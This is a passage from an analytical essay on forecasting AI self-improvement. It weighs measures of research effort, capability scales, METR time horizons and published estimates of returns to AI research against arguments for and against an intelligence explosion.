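In the runner's case, resistance was effort divided by observed progress, so it would have fitted any result and could not be used to predict one. Suppose a laboratory puts 100 researcher-years into an AI system in one year and 200 in the next, and the system gains 10 points on some test each year. The system's resistance was 10 researcher-years per point in the first year and 20 in the second.

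To predict progress, a forecaster needs a count of effort that does not depend on the result, and a claim, made in advance, about how resistance will change. One forecaster might claim that resistance doubles with every 10 points, so it will be 40 in the third year. Another might claim that it rises by 10 with every 10 points, so it will be 30. If the laboratory then puts in 400 researcher-years, the first forecaster predicts a gain of 10 points and the second predicts about 13. A gain of 25 points would refute both claims.

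Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) how a company could measure the growth of its research effort from its accounts. They count human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. The measure does not depend on what the research achieves. Suppose human researchers take 40 per cent of the budget and grow by 10 per cent, experiments take 50 per cent and grow by 20 per cent, and AI researchers take 10 per cent and grow by 50 per cent. Total effort then grows by about 19 per cent.

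The weights are right only if the company correctly judges what each input contributes when it divides its budget. Outsiders also lack the figures, since AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power their own AI researchers use. Total spending is a poor substitute, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages do not, and no existing price index suits the combination of computing power and labour.

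An equation can be true by definition and still help to organise a forecast. A country's population always changes by births minus deaths plus net migration, and demographers use this equation because they can project each part separately. Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to resistance can at least help people find where they disagree. Someone who expects research effort to double and progress to become six times as fast must also expect resistance to fall by two-thirds, and should be able to explain why.

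This is a fair defence, but the ratio is less useful than the demographers' equation. Demographers count deaths directly, whereas resistance has to be calculated from measurements of effort and progress, so errors in either one affect it. If a test overstates progress by half, resistance will seem a third lower than it is.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Even with perfect records of effort, whether resistance is rising can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord's example is chess, where a player's Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of strength, and strength determines the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

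| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in rating points and exponential in its odds of winning, but its probability of winning has almost stopped rising. Ord complains that papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

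The scale affects resistance in the same way. In the next table, strength means the program's odds against the same opponent. It starts at 1, and each doubling adds about 120 rating points.

| Year | Hours of work | Strength at end of year | Hours per unit of strength | Hours per 120 rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
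| 4 | 8,000 | 16 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

Resistance is constant on the odds scale but doubles every year on the rating scale. A sceptic could cite the last column as evidence that the easy improvements have run out, and an optimist could cite the column before it as evidence that they have not, even though the two agree about everything that happened. If both expect the pattern to continue, they also agree that 16,000 hours of work in year 5 will raise the program's strength to 32.

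The scale does matter when someone assumes constant resistance for lack of better information. With 16,000 hours in year 5, constant resistance on the odds scale gives the program a strength of 32. If resistance instead stays at its year-4 level on the rating scale, the program gains 240 points and its strength reaches 64. Bostrom's first solved case assumes constant resistance, so it is a different hypothesis on each scale.

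### Which thresholds survive a change of scale

The growth exponent *p* also depends on the scale. If *p* is 2 for *I*, it is 1.5 for the square of *I*, and a *p* of 0.5 becomes 0.75. Squaring leaves *p* on the same side of 1, but taking logarithms can change the kind of growth. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 is super-exponential, but its base-2 logarithms, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, grow only exponentially.

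Ord shows that the threshold for singular growth is more robust to the choice of measure. If each of two measures rises without limit whenever the other does, then growth that is singular on one is singular on the other, and both reach infinity on the same date. For example, a quantity that follows 1/(1 − *t*) reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also becomes infinite at time 1. The same holds for improvement in rounds, because Ord's theorem requires only that the gains add up without limit.

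Chalmers's warning that an argument for an explosion will probably fail on a logarithmic scale therefore applies to exponential growth but not to singular growth. In practice, though, people can measure growth only over a limited range, where a change of scale can still make fast growth look slow.

Even the threshold for singular growth can depend on the measure if only one of the measures has a ceiling. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and its developers cut the failure rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months and to 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the system never fails. Over the same ten months, its reliability rises in equal steps from 90 to 100 per cent.

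Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

Taking logarithms does not remove the infinity in the reliability example. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes a scale that counts "nines". On this scale, 90 per cent reliability scores 1, 99 per cent scores 2, and 100 per cent scores infinity. The survey points out that going from 95 to 100 per cent can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45, so for some purposes nines are a better scale than percentages. But a system that never fails at simple tasks, and so scores infinity on them, may still be unable to do difficult ones.

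### Computational efficiency

Many recent models of self-improvement use computational efficiency in place of a measure of intelligence. An AI system is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

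Efficiency has a true zero, so "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning. It also converts easily into effort. If AI systems do the research and become twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. This is why many estimates of resistance use efficiency.

Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence does not. He considers it something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In the METR survey, newer AI models seem to reach some scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any cost, which is a reason to think the omission is large. If an old model never solves a problem however long it runs, and a new one solves it for $100, no finite gain in efficiency describes the difference.

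Researchers also rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually measure the growth in capability, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Errors in their assumptions about compute therefore distort their estimates of efficiency, just as errors in measuring progress distort estimates of resistance.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this method has a serious flaw, because algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They give an extreme case in which capability equals compute times algorithm quality, but any quality above the level of compute adds nothing. If compute and quality both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000, and a researcher would correctly conclude that algorithms had become ten times as good. But if quality then rose to 1,000 while compute stayed at 100, the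 usual method would predict another tenfold gain in capability, and the actual gain would be zero.

They also suggest a less pessimistic reading, in which developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, developers might look for algorithms that made better use of small runs.

### Benchmark indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a more direct attempt to measure ability. It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. As with Elo ratings, the zero is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not a third more capable than one with 120. The distance between two models also depends on the curve that Epoch assumes relates capability to test scores. A different curve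 could change the distances without much affecting the ranking.

Growth equations require a quantity that can grow by a percentage, so Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the number *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which makes it almost nine million times as capable on this scale. If they had divided the index by ten first, it would be five times as capable, so neither number means much by itself.

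Their test for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on this choice of scale. It multiplies the response of capability to better algorithms by the response of research effort to capability. On their scale, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. On the gentler scale it would raise capability by only 0.65 per cent, but each 1 per cent gain in capability would raise research effort by ten times as much, so the product would be the same. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence has no units, because capability is an intermediate step and its scale cancels out. Researchers still have to measure efficiency and effort.

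An index leaves out any ability that its benchmarks do not test. A single score also hides how much a model's performance depends on spending. Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems with $10 and 65 per cent with $1,000, while another solves 40 per cent and 80 per cent. Which model is better then depends on the budget. The METR survey therefore recommends taking spending into account when extra money keeps improving the score.

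### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

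A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks. With this slope, it would complete 65 per cent of them when its horizon reached two hours, 77 per cent at four hours and 86 per cent at eight. As in chess, the same progress is exponential on one scale, here the time horizon, and levels off on another, the share of tasks completed.

The curve can also be used to calculate horizons for other success rates, with a formula from METR's March note on modelling assumptions (2026). With the same slope, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent success would have a horizon of about two hours at 80 per cent and three minutes at 99 per cent. The three-minute figure is only an extrapolation. Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that measuring 99 per cent horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

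Kwa also warns against reading the usual figures too precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. All the tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.

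A longer horizon does not translate directly into optimisation power. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

The time horizon is especially weak evidence about the shape of growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that exponential and super-exponential curves fit the data equally well. The exponential curve reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while one of the super-exponential curves reaches it between mid-2028 and early 2032. METR (2026) also acknowledged that the new tasks in its January 2026 update slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

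Kwa thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and that horizons must therefore eventually grow super-exponentially. Ord accepts that a horizon could become infinite, but says this would show only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, whatever their length. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might be far more capable. A horizon is also a length of time rather than a speed, so an infinite horizon would not imply that rounds of improvement were getting shorter.

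The METR survey notes that some comparisons with people also stop working once AI does better than people at every level of spending. Comparing the cost of a fixed result can still work. If a person needs $10,000 to make a program 5 per cent faster and an AI system needs $500, the ratio is 20. But this works only for results that people can achieve, and much of a takeoff would happen beyond that point.

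### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single measure of intelligence may also combine abilities that grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make them useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the self-improvement loop to accelerate. MIRI had earlier expressed a less precise version of this concern, that the skill which improves itself might grow much faster than the abilities people care about.

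Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after eight months, then after another four, two and one. Narrow capability doubles each time, but broad capability gains 16 points, then 8, 4 and 2, because it also depends on data that better algorithms cannot supply. If both patterns continue, narrow capability will reach infinity in month 16, while broad capability will rise by 2 points a month and will have gained only 32 points by then.

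Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Computers can often check quickly whether an algorithm runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Ord similarly suggests that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at work whose quality is hard to score.

The right measure therefore depends on the question. Narrow capability is the relevant measure for judging whether self-improvement will accelerate. Bostrom's takeoff requires broad capability, because it ends only when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Rapid progress in coding and algorithm design is much stronger evidence for accelerating self-improvement than for a takeoff in his sense.

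The division is not clean, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and broad capabilities might then improve quickly too. An efficiency measure might give little warning of this, because it could record the discovery as just another reduction in compute.

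## Estimates of resistance from the history of research

Economists have long estimated something close to resistance, which they call research productivity. They count the people or money going into a field, measure how fast its technology improves, and track how the relation between the two changes. Because they measure effort separately from progress, their estimates are not circular.

### Falling research productivity

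Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two terms:

*growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers*

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10 per cent a year, and some years later the same rate of improvement takes 2,000 researchers. Research productivity has halved, and resistance in Bostrom's sense has doubled if we count gains in percentages.

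Bloom and his co-authors made this calculation for a range of industries, products and firms. They found research effort rising substantially and research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the end of their data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

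In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites similar figures from other fields. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) spent on drug research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar produced about half as much growth. The drug figures are harder to interpret, because the number of approvals also depends on what regulators require.

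An 18-fold rise in researchers implies less resistance than it seems to, because chips improved far more. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Each doubling of chip density therefore took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the paper's use of "harder" and its choice of benchmark. Ideas are getting harder to find if we compare the number of researchers with percentage growth. But by 2014 each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip every year as a researcher in 1971. If we counted transistors instead of doublings, improving chips would seem to have become far easier.

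### Jones's equation

An equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995 makes room for both ways of counting. In Ord's notation it is:

*growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and *L* is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easier ideas run out.

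In Bostrom's terms, *L*^λ is the effort, and resistance depends on whether the gain is a percentage or a fixed amount:

- the effort needed for a 1 per cent gain is proportional to *A*^β
- the effort needed for a gain of one unit is proportional to *A*^(β − 1).

Percentage gains therefore get harder as *A* rises if β is above 0, while absolute gains get harder only if β is above 1. If β is 0.4 and *A* doubles, a 1 per cent gain takes 32 per cent more effort, but a gain of one unit takes 34 per cent less. If β is 1.5, the same doubling multiplies the effort needed by about 2.8 for a 1 per cent gain and 1.4 for a gain of one unit. For chips, the estimate of β is about 0.2 if no work was duplicated, so the record of Moore's law can seem to show rising resistance when gains are measured in percentages and falling resistance when they are measured in absolute terms.

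If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent *p* is 1 − β, so any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to growth in the number of researchers. Technology had made a larger population possible, which produced more ideas.

### What changes when AI does the research

AI could supply the extra researchers much more directly. Ord shows this by supposing that AI systems do all the research and that *A* is how much research labour they supply per unit of compute. With a total amount of compute *C*, research labour is *C* × *A*, and Jones's equation becomes:

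*growth in A per year = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β)*

If compute stays fixed, everything in the last pair of brackets before *A* is constant, so growth depends only on *A*, with an exponent of:

*p = 1 + λ − β*

Improving the software now has two effects. Each doubling of *A* multiplies research effort by 2^λ, because the same chips can run twice as many researchers. It also multiplies the effort needed for the next percentage gain by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

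Eth and Davidson describe the same contest with a different number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *p*, so the symbols in the two papers are easy to confuse.) To find *r* in Jones's equation, suppose researchers and technology both grow at steady rates. The percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *L*^λ / *A*^β, so it can stay steady only if *L*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast. This requires λ times the growth rate of *L* to equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Cumulative research input grows as fast as *L* when growth is steady, and therefore:

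*r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ / β*

Both *p* and *r* equal 1 when λ equals β, are above 1 when λ is larger, and are below 1 when λ is smaller. A forecaster who wants to know only whether software progress would speed up or slow down can therefore use either.

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *p* is 1.2 and *r* is 1.5. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, *p* is 0.8 and *r* is about 0.67. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, so if the first again takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years.

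Historical data give better estimates of *r* than of *p*. A steady record of growing effort and improving technology gives the ratio of λ to β but not their individual values, and different values with the same ratio imply different speeds. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a month. With no duplicated work (λ is 1), the equation reaches infinity after about five months. If λ is 0.6 it takes almost eight months, and if λ is 0.3 it takes 15.

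### Estimates of *r* for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho survey ways of fitting Jones's equation to data and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. All three worked at Epoch AI, and Eth and Davidson collect its estimates for several kinds of software. The right-hand column of the table shows what each estimate would imply if AI did all the research with fixed compute and no duplicated work.

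| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown. According to Eth and Davidson, a preliminary Epoch analysis put *r* at least as high for large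 language models.

They also give a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large datasets became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". Almost half of the algorithm types in the underlying study hardly improved, and the growth in programmers may be a poor measure of the growth in people working on those algorithms.

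Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. The combination of better training methods with later improvements, such as fine-tuning a trained model or giving it better tools, could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures don't measure might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. They reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year and could make the easiest discoveries at each new scale.

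At the bottom of that final range, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at the top it would take 0.71 times as long. The adjustments are large compared with the distance between most of the estimates and 1, and they rest more on judgement than on data. The range therefore fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it gives little reason to favour either a speed-up or a slowdown.

The number of researchers is also a poor measure of research effort. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings, while its software doubles in efficiency five times. Then *r* seems to be about 1.5. If the newcomers were less productive and real effort grew only fivefold, *r* would be about 2.2. If the field also had far more compute, real effort might have grown more than tenfold, and *r* would be lower than 1.5. A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The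 software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports that allowing for compute in this way cuts the estimated returns to labour about threefold, to below 1.

Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that the image-recognition estimate measures how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one. The two have often improved together, but they don't have to. Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same set of estimates. They add that they don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

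All of this work assumes that each doubling of cumulative research brings roughly the same number of doublings in software. Eth and Davidson support the assumption partly by analogy with solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. They also note that American and world research effort grew exponentially for decades while income per person grew exponentially at a slower rate, as Jones's equation predicts. They still consider this assumption one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

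### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues that falling research productivity is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and harder to fool. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds human intelligence by as much as humans exceed mice. He considers this claim extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

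*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, considers whether AI systems doing research might escape this difficulty. It accepts that they have an advantage in handling very large stocks of knowledge, while human researchers must spend longer and longer learning what others have already found. But it argues that the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem being studied, so it will affect any researcher. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large after many cycles of self-improvement.

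The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In an example from Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two researchers, then four, and so on. The table extends their example to two possible futures, one in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes three times as many.

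| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 11th | 1,024 | 115 | 0.1 | 118,098 | 115 |

Research productivity falls in both futures. Even in the easier one, the 11th doubling requires almost 58 times as many papers as the first. But by then there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers to write them, so the doubling takes about three and a half days. In the harder future, it takes more than nine years. Thorstad is right that small declines in productivity compound over many cycles, but the number of AI researchers compounds too. In this example, *r* is about 1.7 in the easier future and 0.63 in the harder one.

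Moore's law has a high *r*, although Thorstad treats it as a prime example of declining productivity. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled four times, so *r* was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for the cost of computing in general and 5 for the chips that run AI, though they suspect that both are too high. Thorstad says the semiconductor industry could not keep multiplying its researchers forever. That is a serious constraint when the researchers are human, but it would matter much less if the extra researchers came from better technology.

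Thorstad's argument is stronger as a warning about how long any acceleration would last. In the middle of the twentieth century, some models of world population fitted the data well but predicted an infinite population in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, an *r* above 1 today is weak evidence about the value of *r* after software has become a million times as efficient.

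Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall, reaching zero at the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do. They see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the human level, since humans are probably only the first species intelligent enough to do science. They also expect the first AI systems capable of automating AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room to make training more efficient. These are reasons to think a lot of improvement is possible, but they don't show how quickly *r* would fall.

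The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 version calls the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The published wording is easier to defend because falling research productivity does not make acceleration implausible. However, the available estimates of *r* fall far short of showing that acceleration would continue over many orders of magnitude.

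If *r* were below 1, progress would slow only gradually. Eth and Davidson suppose that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all AI research. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Research sectors that help one another

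Estimates of *r* for software treat software as a field that improves only itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study networks of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up another. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the paper's condition for acceleration uses a matrix, or grid of numbers, in which each entry is the percentage by which one input accumulates faster when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback, is above 1.

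Links between software and hardware can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose software improves at a rate proportional to *S*^0.6 × *H*^0.5, where *S* is the quality of software and *H* the quality of hardware, and hardware improves at a rate proportional to *H*^0.6 × *S*^0.5. If only one of them improves, its growth exponent is 0.6, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. If both improve together, the exponents add up to 1.1, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents, and the percentage growth rate rises. If each sector helped the other less, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and the percentage growth rate would fall.

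Money can also link the sectors, because more capable AI can raise a company's revenue or the output of the whole economy, which then pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic loops and the research loop add together, so capabilities could accelerate even if neither would be enough alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower. A low *r* for software would therefore count against a sudden explosion on existing hardware, but it would not rule out a longer acceleration in which chips and investment also grew.

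*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that counting AI researchers is not enough, because if only their total number mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would, implausibly, do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own condition, which researchers can estimate by dividing a growth rate by the growth of research effort, much as they estimate *r*.

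### The strength of the present loop

Most estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is while humans still do much of the work. They multiply three responses:

*loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency*

The terms correspond to the steps of a loop in which research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product of the terms is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in human researchers or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

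The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. It corresponds to *r*, except that effort includes compute as well as people. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. They also estimate that the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, so the loop is self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

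Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort responds to better models, so they make a rough calculation from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

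Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. They believe the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the latest point's effect on productivity.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. He calculates in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

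Naam applies the idea of a runaway loop only to a future in which AI research has accelerating returns, not to one in which self-improvement still faces diminishing returns. If he means returns to research itself, this condition is stricter than an explosion requires. In the easier future of the paper-writing example, progress accelerated even though each doubling took more research than the last. Returns have to increase only over the full loop, in which research improves the AI and the improved AI does more research.

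### Why the estimates differ

On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop that had to become 5 to 10 times stronger would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Their formula gives that result if AI has made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Such figures are plausible, since they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The result is also sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list studies that estimate it at 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of leading models, threefold for initial training in general, and 3.5-fold or tenfold when later improvements are included. The table shows the result of their formula for each estimate, with research effort still assumed to triple every year.

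| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about ten, although every input comes from a published estimate. Only the most optimistic combination of inputs gives a result above 1, so the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is fairly robust, but how far it falls short is much less certain.

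Research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster as a result, the return to research is lower than these figures suggest, unless algorithms are also improving faster. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower figure for effort growth because they don't know how much companies spend on each input, and because their estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a study published in 2024. Dividing the two growth rates gives the true return only when progress is steady, so the method will become less reliable if AI starts to speed up research substantially.

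These calculations are compatible with the higher estimates of *r* because they describe a different stage. Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour. The last two terms of the loop then multiply to 1, and the strength of the loop equals *r*. With a fourfold gain in productivity, those two terms currently multiply to about 0.56, because human work and compute still make up much of the effort.

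If the return to research is 1.5, the present loop has a strength of about 0.84, and progress depends on a continuing supply of new researchers and chips. If AI took over all the research and the return stayed the same, the strength would rise to 1.5 and progress would accelerate without that supply. If the return were 0.8, the loop would be too weak to sustain accelerating progress by itself even with all the research automated, unless more capable systems also did better research than earlier ones with the same amount of labour.

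## Limits on turning AI labour into progress

An AI company could multiply its research labour a thousandfold by running more copies of a capable system and still make little extra progress if research also needed something the copies could not supply. That scarce input might be data, computing power for experiments, or good judgement about what to try. A shortage may reduce how much of the extra labour turns into useful effort, make each further gain harder, or only delay gains that will come anyway.

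### Whether a system can improve its own predictions

Benthall looks for such a shortage in prediction. He regards better prediction as part of becoming more intelligent in any field. If prediction is very hard to improve, he argues, a system cannot start an intelligence explosion by modifying itself. He assumes an ideal predictor that follows Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

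*probability of a hypothesis given the data = its prior probability × probability of the data if it is true / overall probability of the data*

The prior probability is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the data arrived. Suppose 1 coin in 100 has two heads, and a coin picked at random lands heads five times in a row. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, so the formula gives a 24 per cent chance that the coin has two heads. A computer cannot improve this answer by calculating faster or to more decimal places, but five more heads would raise the figure to 91 per cent.

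Benthall lists four ways to predict better:

- **Accuracy:** a system can follow Bayes' rule more exactly, until it makes no errors.
- **Speed:** it can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior beliefs:** it would predict better with better ones, but Benthall counts as prior only what a system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- **Data:** it can observe more, and here he sees no upper limit.

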